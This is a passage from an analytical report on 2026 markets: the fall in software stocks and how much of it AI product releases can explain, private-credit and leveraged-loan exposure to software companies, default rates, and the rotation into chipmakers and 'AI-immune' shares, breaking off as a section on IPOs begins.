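The months-long slide before February is harder to attribute. Baker Boyer's *Software Stocks, AI Disruption, and the Importance of Diversification* (2026) put the sector's fall from its October peak at nearly 30%, one of the largest outside a recession in more than 30 years. Software shares fell by more in 2022, nearly 40%, when the US Federal Reserve was raising interest rates quickly. Rising official rates cannot explain the fall that began in October, because the Fed had cut rates three times in 2025 and left them unchanged in January.

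High valuations probably contributed to the fall. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS 2026) reported that concern about high prices led investors to move money from technology into other sectors. Japanese and European shares rose more than American ones, and smaller companies' shares did better than large companies' shares. Such a shift can lower software share prices without any new information about AI. But it was partly connected to AI, since BIS also lists worries about AI spending and disruption among the reasons technology shares fell.

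### Short sellers and forced sales

Short sellers profited from the fall, but their profits do not show how much of it they caused. Hedge funds reportedly gained $24 billion from bets against software shares. If the shares they had sold short fell by a quarter, their positions were worth about $96 billion, or a little over 1% of the software index's value at its peak. Short sellers push prices down when they open their positions and up when they buy the shares back. Chessum found that the proportion of software shares out on loan had been rising since September, so some of the downward pressure came months before the plugins.

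Short sales of IGV are a poor measure of pessimism because investors can also use them to hedge. An investor who owns Salesforce, for example, might short the fund to limit losses if the whole sector falls.

Evidence of forced selling is weaker. When prices fall, investors who bought with borrowed money may have to sell other holdings to repay their lenders. BIS reported that gold and silver prices fell abruptly in late January, partly because investors were closing positions they had financed with debt. The timing is consistent with some of them selling software shares to cover their losses, but BIS does not make that connection.

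Prices usually recover once forced selling ends. Fortune (2026) reported in late March that software shares were about 8% below their level at the end of January. The software index had lost a similar amount in the first week of February, so there was little sign that the fall had reversed. Forced selling is therefore unlikely to explain most of the fall.

### Weak US jobs data

Employers announced 108,435 US job cuts in January, about three times December's total, and weekly claims for unemployment benefits rose to 231,000. Kaohoon International's *Six US Tech Giants Combine for $655 Billion in Capex* (2026) listed these figures among the reasons for investors' caution. Both figures came out on 5 February, too late to explain the fall two days earlier.

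The weak jobs data could have raised or lowered software shares. Fewer employees means fewer software seats sold, but weak data also makes interest-rate cuts more likely, which would support the shares. Traders raised their estimate of the chance of a March cut only slightly, from about 9% to nearly 16%. The jobs data probably mattered less to software shares than the day's other news.

### What the releases can account for

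The software index's losses give a rough limit on how much the new AI products could have caused.

| Trading days | Loss | Share of seven-day loss | Main news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January to 2 February | About $570 billion | 53% | Microsoft and ServiceNow results; plugins from Friday |
| 3–4 February | About $260 billion | 24% | Response to the plugins |
| 5 February | About $255 billion | 23% | Alphabet's spending, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex, jobs data |

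Most of the $260 billion lost on 3 and 4 February can reasonably be attributed to the plugins, after a small deduction for the wider market. The new models were released too late to explain the losses on Thursday, 5 February, but they could have affected prices on Friday and Monday. Including all of Thursday's losses would bring the total to about $515 billion, still less than half of the seven-day loss, and would wrongly attribute the effect of Alphabet's spending plan to the new models.

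These limits apply to particular releases, not to the fear of AI in general. That fear is a likely reason ServiceNow fell after good results, before the plugins were released. A gradual loss of confidence in software has no single date, so an event study cannot measure it well.

The plugins may also have affected the timing of sales more than the decision to sell. Olson (2026) argued in *Claude AI May Make Analyst Groupthink Even Worse* that many investors used the news to leave "positions they were already nervous about". If so, some of those shares would have fallen later even without the plugins. An event study would still attribute the whole abnormal return on 3 February to the news, because it measures how prices moved that day, not what investors would otherwise have done.

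## Loans to software companies

Prices of loans to software companies fell along with software shares in early February. Most of the borrowers were companies that private equity firms had bought with borrowed money, not listed companies such as Salesforce. Like shareholders, the lenders had counted on customers to keep renewing their subscriptions for years.

### How private equity bought software companies

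A private equity firm invests money for pension funds and other clients by buying whole companies and trying to sell them later at a profit. In a leveraged buyout, it pays part of the price with a loan that the company has to repay. Suppose a firm buys a software company for $10 billion, using $6 billion of its clients' money and a $4 billion loan. If the company's value rises by 30% to $13 billion, the owner's stake grows by 50% to $9 billion. If the value falls by 40% to $6 billion, the stake shrinks by two-thirds to $2 billion.

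Lenders compare the size of the loan with the value of the company. The $4 billion loan is 40% of the company's value at the time of the purchase and 67% after the fall. A sale of the company would still raise enough to repay the lenders. But if the company lost another third of its value, the owner's stake would be wiped out, and the lenders would bear any further loss.

Private equity firms spent about $200 billion on software companies in 2021, $190 billion in 2022 and a record $203 billion in 2025, according to PitchBook's *Software at a Crossroads* (2026). From 2020 to 2025, their sales of software companies totaled about half of what they spent on purchases. They therefore still owned many companies bought during the boom of 2021 and 2022, and those companies had loans to repay.

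Software companies had predictable revenue, high margins and costs they could cut, so lenders let them borrow more than companies in other industries (Lee and Fu, 2026, *Direct lenders hit hard as credit market reels from war and AI*). Some lenders accepted borrowers with little or no profit. *Private Credit* (Vukelj, 2026) describes recurring-revenue loans, which lenders base on a company's subscription revenue instead of its earnings. The covenants in these loans, which are conditions the borrower has to keep meeting, first test recurring revenue and later switch to testing earnings or cash flow. A company that grows more slowly than planned could fail the later test even if most of its customers stay.

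### Who holds the loans

Loans for software buyouts come mainly from two markets, leveraged loans and private credit. A bank usually arranges a leveraged loan and sells pieces of it to investors, who can then trade them. Many pieces go to collateralized loan obligations (CLOs), funds that hold a pool of loans and pay their investors in a fixed order, so those paid last take the first losses. In private credit, investment funds lend directly to the company and mostly keep the loan.

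The BIS's *Private credit's software lending meets AI disruption* (2026) estimates that direct loans to SaaS companies grew from almost $8 billion in 2015 to over $500 billion by the end of 2025, when they made up 19% of all direct loans. Business development companies (BDCs), US funds that lend to smaller or privately owned companies, make about a fifth of direct loans in the United States. Over 15% of their lending in 2025 went to SaaS companies. BDCs publish their holdings every quarter, so much of the public evidence about private credit comes from them.

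Morgan Stanley estimated that software companies accounted for $235 billion, or 16%, of the $1.5 trillion US leveraged-loan market, according to a Reuters report by Siddarth S. Figures from the rating agency Fitch, in another Reuters report by Tracy and Azhar, imply a smaller total of about $156 billion, probably because Fitch defines software more narrowly. By Morgan Stanley's count, half of the software loans were rated B- or lower, which signals a high risk of default, and only 7% had the stronger rating of BB.

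Few of these loans were due soon. Fitch expected 0.5% of software loans to fall due in 2026 and 6% in 2027. Morgan Stanley calculated that about 30% were due by 2028, compared with 22% for the whole market. If the two firms' figures are comparable, nearly a quarter of software loans were due in 2028 alone.

### Why the danger comes at refinancing

Many buyout loans last seven years, and the company repays little of the principal before the end, according to EconoTimes' *Software Loan Yields Rise Above 13% as $65 Billion Maturity Wall Nears* (2026). Until then, lenders generally cannot demand repayment just because the company has lost value, as long as it pays its interest and meets its covenants. When the loan falls due, the company normally repays it with a new loan, whose size and interest rate depend on what lenders think of the company then.

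The steady-growth formula shows how a company can pay its interest for years and still be unable to refinance. If investors require a 10% return and expect 5% growth, a company that will produce $500 million of cash next year, before interest, is worth $10 billion. If they lower their growth forecast to about 1.7%, its value drops to $6 billion, even though next year's cash is unchanged. The interest rates in the table are roughly the yields on software loans early in 2026 and in late November.

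| | At the buyout | At refinancing |
|---|---|---|
| Company's value | $10 billion | $6 billion |
| Loan to repay | $4 billion | $4 billion |
| Loan as a share of value | 40% | 67% |
| New loan available at 40% of value | $4 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Yearly cash before interest | $500 million | $500 million |
| Yearly interest on $4 billion | $360 million at 9% | $520 million at 13% |

At 13%, interest on the full $4 billion would cost more than the company earns. It could afford a $2.4 billion loan, but someone would have to provide the remaining $1.6 billion. The owner might put in more money, though it would hesitate if it expected the company's value to keep falling. Otherwise it could sell the company or hand it over to the lenders. The existing lenders could also extend the loan, usually in return for more interest or stricter terms.

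PitchBook calls slower growth "manageable" for lenders and considers falling revenue a material risk. Its worst case, in which AI quickly replaces the borrower's product, is less likely. The example suggests that slower growth alone could be a serious problem for a heavily indebted company whose loan is due soon.

### Loan prices and lenders' shares in February

Investors call a loan distressed when its price falls far enough to suggest a serious risk of default, often below 80 cents for each dollar owed. An investor who pays 80 cents on the dollar for a loan with 9% interest and three years left will earn about 18% a year if the borrower repays in full. The borrower's interest bill does not change when the loan's price falls, but new lenders will want a similar return.

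In the four weeks to 4 February, more than $17.7 billion of US technology loans fell to distressed prices, bringing the total to about $46.9 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Distressed Software Loans Swell by $18 Billion in Span of Weeks* (2026). SaaS companies owed most of this debt. Those four weeks began before Anthropic released Cowork, so the plugins cannot have caused the whole increase. Distressed software loans kept growing after the worst week for shares and reached a record $40.5 billion in March, according to EconoTimes.

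Borrowing also became harder. Tracy and Azhar reported on 23 February that no new leveraged loans for software companies were coming to market. Team.blue, a European company, postponed extending a €1.35 billion loan due in September 2029. Even companies with stronger credit were waiting for prices to recover. Few software loans were due in 2026, so most borrowers could wait.

Shares in the lenders also fell. In the first week of February, Blue Owl Capital was down 13% at one point, and others linked to Ares, KKR, Blackstone, TPG and Apollo fell 8% to 10%, according to Alternative Credit Investor's *Private credit firms take hit on exposure to software selloff*. The article describes them as BDCs, but Blue Owl Capital manages BDCs and other funds. Its profits depend on management fees, so its shares can fall when clients withdraw money, even if every borrower pays.

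According to the Bank for International Settlements, shares in business development companies (BDCs) fell by about 10% on average between October and February, a third as much as software shares. BDCs with many software loans did about 5 percentage points worse than those with few. That gap is better evidence of investors' fears about software than the average fall, which also reflects anything else that hurt BDCs.

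Suppose a BDC has $200 million of loans and has borrowed $100 million. Its net asset value, what it owns minus what it owes, is $100 million. If 15% of its loans are to software companies and those loans lose a third of their value, the BDC loses $10 million, or 10% of its net asset value. Software loans would have to lose that much to justify, on their own, a 10% fall in the BDC's shares.

A listed BDC's shares can trade below its net asset value. If that value is $20 a share and investors pay $16, the discount is 20%. The manager estimates the value of loans that rarely trade, so a wide discount may mean that investors think the estimate is too high, or that they want a higher return for the risk. The BIS found that discounts widened as software shares fell, possibly because investors doubted the managers' valuations.

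Some BDCs reported large losses, but mostly for other reasons. BlackRock TCP's loan markdowns cut its net asset value by 19% in one quarter. The loans it wrote down to zero included one to Razor Group, which buys businesses that sell on Amazon. Lee and Fu reported that FS KKR, another listed BDC, took its first AI-related loss on the translation company Lionbridge.

### Blue Owl and the limits on withdrawals

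Blue Owl became the best-known example of investors' doubts about private credit. It had called off a merger of two of its BDCs, and in February it sold $1.4 billion of assets to return money to investors. Its shares fell about 45% in the year to 1 October, according to KSL's *Blue Owl flagship fund withdrawal requests slow as private credit turmoil eases*.

Two of its BDCs are not listed on an exchange. Investors leave these "non-traded" funds by selling their shares back to the fund, which usually buys no more than 5% of all shares in a quarter. Without such a limit, the fund might have to sell loans quickly at low prices to pay departing investors, at the expense of those who stay.

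In the third quarter, investors in the $35.1 billion Blue Owl Credit Income Corp. asked to sell 16.8% of its shares. The fund bought 5%, so an investor who asked for $10,000 received about $3,000. At Blue Owl Technology Income Corp., where software makes up much of the portfolio, investors asked to sell 39%, and one who asked for $10,000 received about $1,300. If those investors all wanted to leave and no new money came in, paying them would take about ten quarters.

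Most withdrawal requests at the technology fund came from investors asking again for money they had not received earlier, so the total overstates new demand to withdraw. The fund also has an unusually concentrated group of shareholders, many of them in Asia. So its loans to software companies are only one likely reason for the difference between the two funds.

Across both funds, requests fell from a record $5.4 billion in the first quarter to $4.7 billion in the second and $4.2 billion in the third. Blackstone received requests for 7.9% of its $82 billion flagship private credit fund in the first quarter and paid them all, partly with $400 million from the company and its employees. Requests at a Goldman Sachs fund had fallen to 2% by the third quarter, according to KSL's *Private credit roundup*.

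Fitch found that redemption requests at 13 non-traded business development companies (BDCs) averaged 9.8% in the third quarter, down from 10.3% in the second. Kelly (2026), in *Pace of investors selling nontraded BDCs slows but remains significant, says Fitch*, gives a historical average of about 3% a quarter for established funds. Mark Goldberg, a former brokerage chief, told Kelly he expected the backlog to take many quarters to clear.

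Individual investors were leaving private credit funds, but large institutions were still putting money in. The funds raised $190 billion in the first half of 2026, 53% more than a year earlier (Randall, 2026, *Private credit defaults hit 5-year highs even as fundraising surges*). This makes a general shortage of loans less likely, although lenders can still refuse to lend to software companies.

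### Default forecasts and the lenders' replies

The bank UBS published the most alarming forecast on 2 February, the day before the plugins set off heavy selling. It estimated that if AI caused an "aggressive" disruption among corporate borrowers, default rates could reach 13% in private credit, 8% for leveraged loans and 4% for high-yield bonds, which are issued by companies with low credit ratings. Bloomberg's *Private Credit Defaults Would Hit 13% in UBS Worst Case for AI* (2026) describes this as UBS's worst case, not the outcome it thought most likely. UBS's head of credit strategy, Matthew Mish, expected the disruption to take about two years.

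Morgan Stanley told clients in early February that a near-term spike in leveraged-loan defaults was unlikely. In mid-March it predicted that the default rate in direct lending would climb to 8%, according to Bloomberg's *Morgan Stanley Sees Private Credit Default Rates Reaching 8%* (2026). Its analysts said AI had not yet materially affected borrowers' finances. They based the forecast on software companies' heavy debts, the small margin by which earnings covered interest, and the large volume of loans coming due.

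Fitch's default rate for US private credit was 5.8% in the twelve months to January, according to Funds Society. If software companies account for 20% of borrowers and defaults elsewhere stay at 5.8%, roughly 17% of software companies would have to default for the overall rate to reach the 8% forecast, and roughly 42% for it to reach the 13% in UBS's scenario. UBS's scenario probably requires fewer than 42% of software companies to default, because AI could also harm borrowers in other industries.

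Lenders thought some software companies were more at risk than others. KBRA (2026), a credit-rating agency with access to the accounts of more than 2,400 private equity-backed borrowers, called sector-wide stress assumptions inappropriate. It argued that companies with their own data, or with products that customers depend on for daily work, would be harder to replace. Software companies owed $224 billion, or 22%, of the debt it assessed.

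In March, KBRA (2026) examined 495 software and technology companies and judged that 165 had a relatively high risk from AI. Of those 165, 41 had loans due by mid-2027. If all 41 defaulted, KBRA's measure of borrowers in or near payment default would rise from 3.4% to 4.8%. KBRA took this as strong evidence that widespread AI-driven defaults were unlikely.

The test is reassuring about 2026 and early 2027, but it leaves out most of the refinancing risk because far more software loans fall due in 2028. If all 165 high-risk companies defaulted, KBRA's measure would rise to about 10%. This assumption is extreme but closer to the one UBS made. The 165 companies already had the weakest finances in the group, and many had falling sales. KBRA thought lenders and owners were probably aware of the problem and managing it.

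Fund managers mostly said investors were reacting to bad publicity. Marc Lipschultz, Blue Owl's co-chief executive, told analysts in the summer that "credit health remains strong" in its direct lending. Joel Holsinger of Ares also thought borrowers' finances were generally good, but acknowledged early signs of stress. These managers earn fees from the funds, so the default figures are better evidence than their assurances.

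### What happened to defaults

Published default rates vary widely because they are based on different borrowers and different definitions of default. The table uses figures from *Fed Rate Hike Squeezes an Already Stressed Private Credit Sector* (Noto, 2026), *US private credit defaults hit record 9.2%* (The Star, 2026), *Defaults rise as credit quality weakens in Q1 2026* (Gilmore, 2026), and *Private Credit Defaults Signal Growing Borrower Stress* (Noto, 2026).

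| Measure | Latest rate | Earlier rate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitch, broad measure | 6.3%, year to August 2026 | 6.1%, year to July 2026 | About 1,300 borrowers |
| Fitch, narrower measure | 9.2%, 2025 | 8.1%, 2024 | 302 mostly smaller companies |
| Morningstar DBRS | 4%, early 2026 | 2.8%, early 2025 | Borrowers it rates |
| Houlihan Lokey, by number of loans | 3.7%, third quarter of 2026 | 2.5%, second quarter | Includes covenant breaches |
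| Houlihan Lokey, by amount owed | 1.5%, third quarter of 2026 | 0.8%, second quarter | Includes covenant breaches |

Fitch's 6.3% default rate was a record for its broad measure, but software companies did not cause it. In the year to August, 0.6% of software borrowers defaulted, down from 2% a year earlier and the lowest rate of any major sector. Healthcare and industrial companies had the highest rates, at 9.9%. Fitch can count a company as in default even if it has not missed a payment, for example if lenders extend its loan because it is in trouble. Missed payments made up only 8% of defaults over the year.

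Nearly half of the defaults involved deferred interest or payment in kind, in which the borrower adds interest to its debt instead of paying cash. A company that does this for three years on a $100 million loan at 10% ends up owing $133 million. This gives the company time to recover, but if it doesn't, the larger debt is harder to refinance. Payment-in-kind loans rose from about 5.4% of BDC loans in early 2022 to 9.8% in early 2026, according to Federal Reserve Bank of Boston research that Randall cites.

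Houlihan Lokey, an investment bank, attributed about 98% of its third-quarter increase to covenant breaches. Chris Cessna, a managing director there, told Noto that a breach is an early warning and often ends in a waiver or new terms rather than a loss. Healthcare again had the highest rate, mainly because companies had borrowed heavily to buy other healthcare providers.

Most of Blue Owl's software borrowers were also still paying. At Blue Owl Technology Finance Corp., loans to software companies that had stopped paying reliably made up 0.6% of the portfolio's original cost and 0.1% of its current estimated value, which implies that the fund valued those loans at less than a third of what it had paid for them. Analysts at Truist Securities said the median borrower's revenue growth and cash-flow margin had been stable for four quarters.

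These figures are strong evidence against the claim that AI had already made many software companies unable to pay their interest, but much weaker evidence that the companies can refinance. A borrower whose loan falls due in 2028 stays out of the 0.6% as long as it pays interest until then, even if it will then be unable to refinance.

Some companies have already postponed repayment by extending their loans. The cybersecurity companies Proofpoint and Sophos both did so in the leveraged-loan market. Proofpoint extended $4.3 billion of loans in July. Sophos extended $1.66 billion and €450 million around the start of October, after talks about refinancing with private lenders failed. An extension can mean that lenders are confident in the borrower or that the borrower lacks alternatives. The failed talks suggest that Sophos's alternatives were limited.

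Lenders were also making fewer new loans to software companies. Software accounted for 15% of the value of direct loans to private equity-backed companies by early October, down from 22% in 2025, Vukelj found. But lenders still competed for some borrowers. The merger of Highspot and Seismic, which sell software for sales teams, attracted a loan of more than $600 million at 4.75 percentage points above the benchmark interest rate. The loan had a recurring-revenue covenant of the kind common during the boom. Lenders considered Calero's expense-management software more exposed to AI, and the company had to pay 6.5 percentage points above the benchmark.

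### The effects of AI and the Iran war

Private credit defaults were rising before the February selloff and before the US-Israeli war with Iran began on 28 February, and neither AI nor the war can explain that earlier increase. Fitch's broad default rate was already 5.6% in December 2025. It reached 6% in April, when consumer products companies had the highest rate, at 11.1%, according to Bloomberg's *US Private Credit Defaults Hit New Record of 6% in April* (2026).

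The war affected borrowers in every industry through energy prices, inflation and interest rates. Fitch said in August that the conflict had made lower interest rates less likely in the near term, the Chinese news service Caixin reported. In September, the Federal Reserve raised its main rate by a quarter of a percentage point, its first increase since 2023. Most direct loans have floating rates, and the increase adds $10 million a year to the interest on a $4 billion floating-rate loan.

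Lyle Margolis, who heads North American private credit at Fitch, said uncertainty about rates and inflation had made it harder for owners to sell struggling companies before their loans came due. In *美国私募信贷违约率升至6.3%，再创新高，软件行业违约率却降至0.6%*, 杨 reports this explanation alongside the low software default rate. Together they suggest that borrowing costs and a weak market for company sales contributed much more than AI to the increase in defaults during 2026.

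AI had a clearer effect on loan prices. The $17.7 billion of technology loans became distressed before the war, and software loans fell sharply again at the end of February. Prices later recovered temporarily, but software loan yields had risen from around 9% early in the year to above 13% by late November, according to EconoTimes. The gap between software and wider market yields grew from about one percentage point in January to more than three. On those figures, roughly half of the four-point increase was specific to software, and the rest came from higher rates across the market. EconoTimes does not name a source for the yields, so this split is only approximate.

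Higher yields matter most to companies whose loans are due in 2028 and 2029. EconoTimes put those loans at about $65 billion, roughly $45 billion of which was rated B- or lower. Blue Owl's managers expect stronger software companies to be able to extend their loans on stricter terms. Weaker ones may have to repay a large part of their debt, and their owners could end up selling the companies or handing them to the lenders.

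## The shares that rose while technology fell

Seven of the S&P 500's 11 sectors rose in February 2026, while software shares and loans to software companies lost value. This is a rotation, in which investors sell one group of shares and buy another instead of taking their money out of the market. Every share sale has a buyer, so the clearest sign of a rotation is a change in relative prices.

### How an index can hold steady

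The S&P 500 weights each company by its market value. Suppose software companies make up 10% of such an index and their shares fall 18%. That takes 1.8 percentage points off the index. If the other 90% rises 2%, it adds 1.8 points, and the index does not move.

S&P also publishes a version of the S&P 500 that gives every company the same weight. The two can differ widely because the ten largest companies account for roughly 39% of the ordinary index, according to *As Mega Caps Stall, Equal Weight Makes a Comeback* (2026). If those ten each fell by 5% and the other 490 each rose by 3%, the ordinary index would fall by about 0.1%, while the equal-weight version would rise by about 2.8%.

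| | Weight of the ten largest | Effect of the ten largest | Effect of the other 490 | Index return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary index | 39% | −1.95 points | +1.83 points | −0.1% |
| Equal-weighted index | 2% | −0.10 points | +2.94 points | +2.8% |

More shares rose than fell on eight of the first ten trading days of February, though the S&P 500 gained on only four, according to Cetera's *Wider Participation Supports Market Resilience* (2026). Hackett (2026), in *Is the rotation for real?*, found that the equal-weighted S&P 500 had made its best start to a year relative to the standard index since 1992.

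*Market dispersion widens as mega-caps stumble, equal-weight index takes lead* (Scheid, 2026) reports that by late February the equal-weighted index had returned more than four times as much as the S&P 500 for the year. The ratio exaggerates the difference, because the S&P 500 gained only about 0.5% in January and February combined, and four times that is 2%.

### February's gains and losses

Some of the returns in the table cover periods longer or shorter than a month, because monthly figures are not available for every group. The February figures come from S&P Global, those for energy and materials from E*TRADE's *Sources of strength* (2026), and the figure for the Magnificent Seven from GDN Online's *Global AI trade splintering after investors become more selective*.

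| Group | Return | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities | +9.9% | February |
| Small companies (Russell 2000) | +0.7% | February |
| S&P 500 | −0.9% | February |
| Technology sector | −4% | February |
| Consumer discretionary | −5.4% | February |
| Energy | +22% | 1 January to 25 February |
| Materials | +17% | 1 January to 25 February |
| Software index | −23% | 1 January to 24 February |
| A Magnificent Seven fund | −5% | Week to 6 February |

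Energy was the second-best sector in February, behind utilities, which gained 9.9%. Roughly half or more of energy's 22% gain must therefore have come in January, before Anthropic released the Cowork plugins. Industrial companies were also ahead of technology for the year by mid-February, according to Hackett.

Consumer discretionary, which covers things people can put off buying, was the worst-performing sector, yet only 19 of its 48 companies fell. Amazon has a large weight in the sector, so the sector's return partly reflects the reaction to Amazon's spending plan.

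The technology sector lost 4%, but six of the month's ten best performers in the S&P 500 were technology companies. Investors bought shares in chipmakers, especially those that make memory for AI systems, and sold software shares.

Nvidia's rise on 6 February is the best-known example. Its shares were up 7% during trading, according to Reuters, and closed 7.8% higher (Choe, 2026, *Dow soars by 1,200 points to top 50,000 for the first time*). Amazon had announced its $200 billion plan the evening before, and much of that money would go to chip suppliers. But Nvidia had fallen just over 10% earlier that week, so it still ended the week about 3% lower.

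The Dow closed at 50,115.67 that day, up 2.5% and above 50,000 for the first time. Its five biggest gainers that afternoon were Nvidia, the industrial companies Caterpillar and 3M, and the banks Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase, according to The Washington Times (2026). The Dow holds only 30 companies and weights them by share price instead of market value, so it is a poor measure of the whole market. The S&P 500 rose 2% on the day but ended the week lower.

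Smaller companies did better, with the Russell 2000 gaining 3.6% on 6 February. Choe noted that their profits can depend more on the US economy than those of large international companies. They were already ahead before the selloff, with the Russell 2000 up 5.3% in January and the S&P 500 up 1.4%, according to S&P Global's *S&P 500 rises 1.4% in January; small-cap stocks outperform* (2026). The Russell 2000's lead shrank to 1.6 percentage points in February.

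### The two meanings of "K-shaped"

Economists call a recovery K-shaped when some people do better while others do worse, like the rising and falling arms of the letter. In TrendLabs' *The K-Shape Is Real. Software Lost* (2026), market analyst JC Parets applied the term to technology shares, an idea he credited to a friend, Riley Rosebee. Since 29 October, chipmakers had gained 24.8% and software companies had lost 35.6%, while the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq 100 had hardly moved. The figures suggest that Parets was writing around April.

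Parets saw the fall in software shares as a loss the market could absorb rather than an early warning for other shares, because equal-weighted technology indexes and the shares of smaller technology companies had just reached record highs.

The older meaning of "K-shaped" concerns households. Capital Analytics Associates' *AI Boom Underpinning a K-Shaped Economy?* (2026) argued in February that the forces lifting markets were also deepening the divide between households. A University of Michigan survey published on 6 February also showed a divide. Choe reported that confidence improved most among people who owned shares and stayed at "dismal levels" among those who did not.

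The K-shaped economy and the K-shaped market are easy to confuse because rising shares make their owners richer. But a household could be on the upper arm of the economy's K while its shares in Adobe and Intuit were on the lower arm of the market's.

### AI immunity and simpler explanations

Josh Brown, who runs the investment adviser Ritholtz Wealth Management, thought investors were looking for companies that AI could not replace. Brown called their shares HALO, for "heavy assets, low obsolescence". A company qualified if a language model could not replicate what it makes or sells. *The Analog World*, a post on the blog Downtown Josh Brown, gives examples that include trucks, chips, chocolate, coffee and medical offices. Brown wrote that industrial and consumer-staples shares were performing well, but warned that investors would take the idea to "a ridiculous place".

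Morgan Stanley put together a basket of HALO shares covering materials, utilities, railroads, pipelines, waste management, defense and signal towers, according to TMTPost's *Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs Recommend HALO Assets* (2026). Semafor's *Wall Street's HALO trade ramps up* (2026) reported that shares in McDonald's and the tractor maker John Deere also rose.

The main problem with Brown's explanation is that the rotation started too early. Goldman Sachs found that companies with heavy physical assets had been ahead since early 2025, according to The H.E.A.T. Formula, an investment newsletter. The economist Ed Yardeni, quoted in the Barron's article *Want Stocks With AI Immunity?*, traced the shift to late October 2025, when the investor Michael Burry questioned whether spending on AI infrastructure would pay off. Yardeni thought investors started looking for immunity to AI later,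 after software shares had fallen. It is less clear whether January's gains came before that search, because Claude Cowork came out on 12 January and software shares were already falling.

Many of the winners also had other reasons to rise. Exxon Mobil was up 25% for the year by late February, according to The Daily Upside (2026), and the price of crude oil had risen by as much as 16%. E*TRADE thought expected demand for power from AI data centers had helped natural gas companies. The same demand could help utilities. Chipmakers depend on AI spending even more. These companies pass Brown's test, but their shares could fall sharply if customers stopped building data centers. McDonald's is a clearer example of a company immune to AI, since its product isn't made by AI and AI companies don't buy much of it.

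Stronger economic growth could explain the gains of industrial and small companies. A widely used index of US manufacturing showed an 11th straight month of expansion in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026), so the expansion began in January, which was a strong month for small companies. This explanation fits February less well, because the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell by 0.29 percentage points to 3.97%, according to YCharts (2026). Investors usually accept lower yields when they expect slower growth or want safety.

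Lower yields probably helped utilities, which borrow heavily and pay steady dividends, but they cannot explain why software fell. If the return investors require drops from 10% to 9.7%, the steady-growth formula raises the value of a company growing at 5% a year by about 6%, and that of a company with no growth by about 3%. Lower interest rates should therefore have helped software shares more than those of slow-growing companies. TMTPost's summary of Goldman's research lists rising rates among the pressures favoring HALO shares, but yields fell in February.

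Low valuations explain little of what investors bought. By late April chip shares traded at 23 times forward earnings, above their ten-year average of 19, while a broad software index traded at 22 times, according to a Bloomberg article carried by Advisor Perspectives (2026). Investors paid slightly more for chipmakers because they expected faster profit growth. Analysts had raised their forecast of chip companies' 2027 earnings growth from 25.5% in late January to 35%. Morningstar's *Can UK Stocks Still Outperform as Investors Look Beyond AI Tech?* (2026) described energy and mining shares, two of the main HALO groups, as highly valued.

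Fear of AI therefore explains what investors sold in February better than what they bought. It accounts for the heavy losses among software companies and legal publishers, while oil prices, falling yields and data-center spending account for many of the gains. La Monica (2026), in *The Anti-AI Trade Is Red Hot. Here's What's Beating Artificial-Intelligence Stocks*, quotes another motive, that investors simply needed to diversify after a long period of enthusiasm for AI.

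### From chips back to software

The gap between chipmakers and software companies widened in the spring. The S&P 500 had its worst quarter since 2022 in the first three months of the year, though 236 of its shares rose, according to Sriram, who writes for the broker Stake. A large chip fund gained 32% in April. On 23 April the fund rose 1.1% while the software fund IGV fell 5.8%, the widest one-day gap in data going back to late 2011.

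Professional investors disagreed about how long the divergence could last. Kevin Shea of BNY Wealth thought it "looks rational", because chip companies could not meet demand while software companies were finding it harder to close deals. Jonathan Krinsky, who studies price patterns at the broker BTIG, called the rise in chip shares "extreme/unsustainable" after the Philadelphia Semiconductor index had climbed 47% in 18 straight days of gains.

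Chip shares kept rising for two more months, and the chip index finished the first half of the year up 101%. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI chip stocks lost 12% in two days* that the index then fell 6.3% on 1 July and 5.4% on 2 July. The Dow closed at a record 52,900 on 2 July, helped by a 5% rise in Apple. By late July the chip index had lost 17% for the month, according to Wittenstein and Vlastelica. It was still up about 67% since January.

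Some of the investors leaving chipmakers bought shares in software companies, which by then looked cheap and still had growing earnings, according to Morningstar's *As Chip Stocks Sell Off, Hints of a Rotation Into Software* (2026). Valuation explains this move much better than it explains February's. International Business Times' *Wall Street's AI Trade Just Flipped. Software Stocks Climb As Chips Fall* (2026) put the shift at trillions of dollars of market value, a figure that reflects changes in share prices rather than the amount of money investors moved.

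From July to September, the software index had its largest quarterly gain since the second quarter of 2020, according to *US software stocks hit 2026 highs as AI disruption fears fade* (Sunil, 2026). Adam Turnquist of LPL Financial said software had "recaptured the leadership reins" and expected it to keep outperforming chipmakers. The shares on the upper and lower arms of Parets's K had changed places within about six months.

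Chipmakers' shares fell sharply again in November. The Democrats' victory in the midterm elections made investors fear a political backlash against data centers, according to Herbert (2026), in *أسهم شركات البرمجيات تنجو من تراجع الذكاء الاصطناعي*, a Financial Times article published in Arabic by Al Bayan. By 26 November the S&P 500's chip and software groups were both slightly down for the year, though software had fallen less. The S&P chip group's return cannot be compared directly with the Philadelphia index's 101% gain in the first half, because the S&P group gives Nvidia far more weight. Max Uleer of Deutsche Bank said investors now saw chipmakers as they had seen software six to nine months earlier.

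Herbert also reports data from State Street, a bank that holds shares in custody for large institutions and can therefore see their holdings change. In the weeks before the article, these clients sharply cut their chip holdings and added to their software holdings. This is better evidence of a rotation than prices alone, but it covers only one bank's clients in the autumn, and Herbert gives no amounts. Earlier in the year, hedge funds had tended to hold more chip shares and fewer software shares than the market indexes.

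Shares outside technology continued to rise on many days when AI shares fell. More than 300 companies in the S&P 500 gained on 22 October during a slump in technology, according to MarketWatch's *The stock market is splitting in two* (2026). The direction could reverse from one day to the next. On 1 December technology gained 1.7% and health care lost 1.5%, but the next day investors moved out of technology and health care rose 1.7%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026).

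On 4 December the technology sector fell about 3.8% while health care rose 1.6% and consumer staples 1%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *US stocks closed lower; Technology lags while Health Care leads the rally* (2026). Der Stieg (2026) calculated in *Beneath the Index* that the S&P 500 ended that week 0.01% lower, though its industrial companies gained 3.3%.

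## Technology companies going public

Investors' preference for companies that AI could not easily replace also affected which companies could sell new shares in February 2026. In the week of the selloff, an electrical-equipment maker, a furniture chain and a baby-food brand listed in New York. Liftoff Mobile, a highly profitable company whose software helps app makers advertise, called off its listing hours before trading was due to start.

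### How a company goes public

In an initial public offering (IPO), a company sells shares to the public for the first time and lists them on an exchange. Anthropic's offering in November followed the usual US steps:

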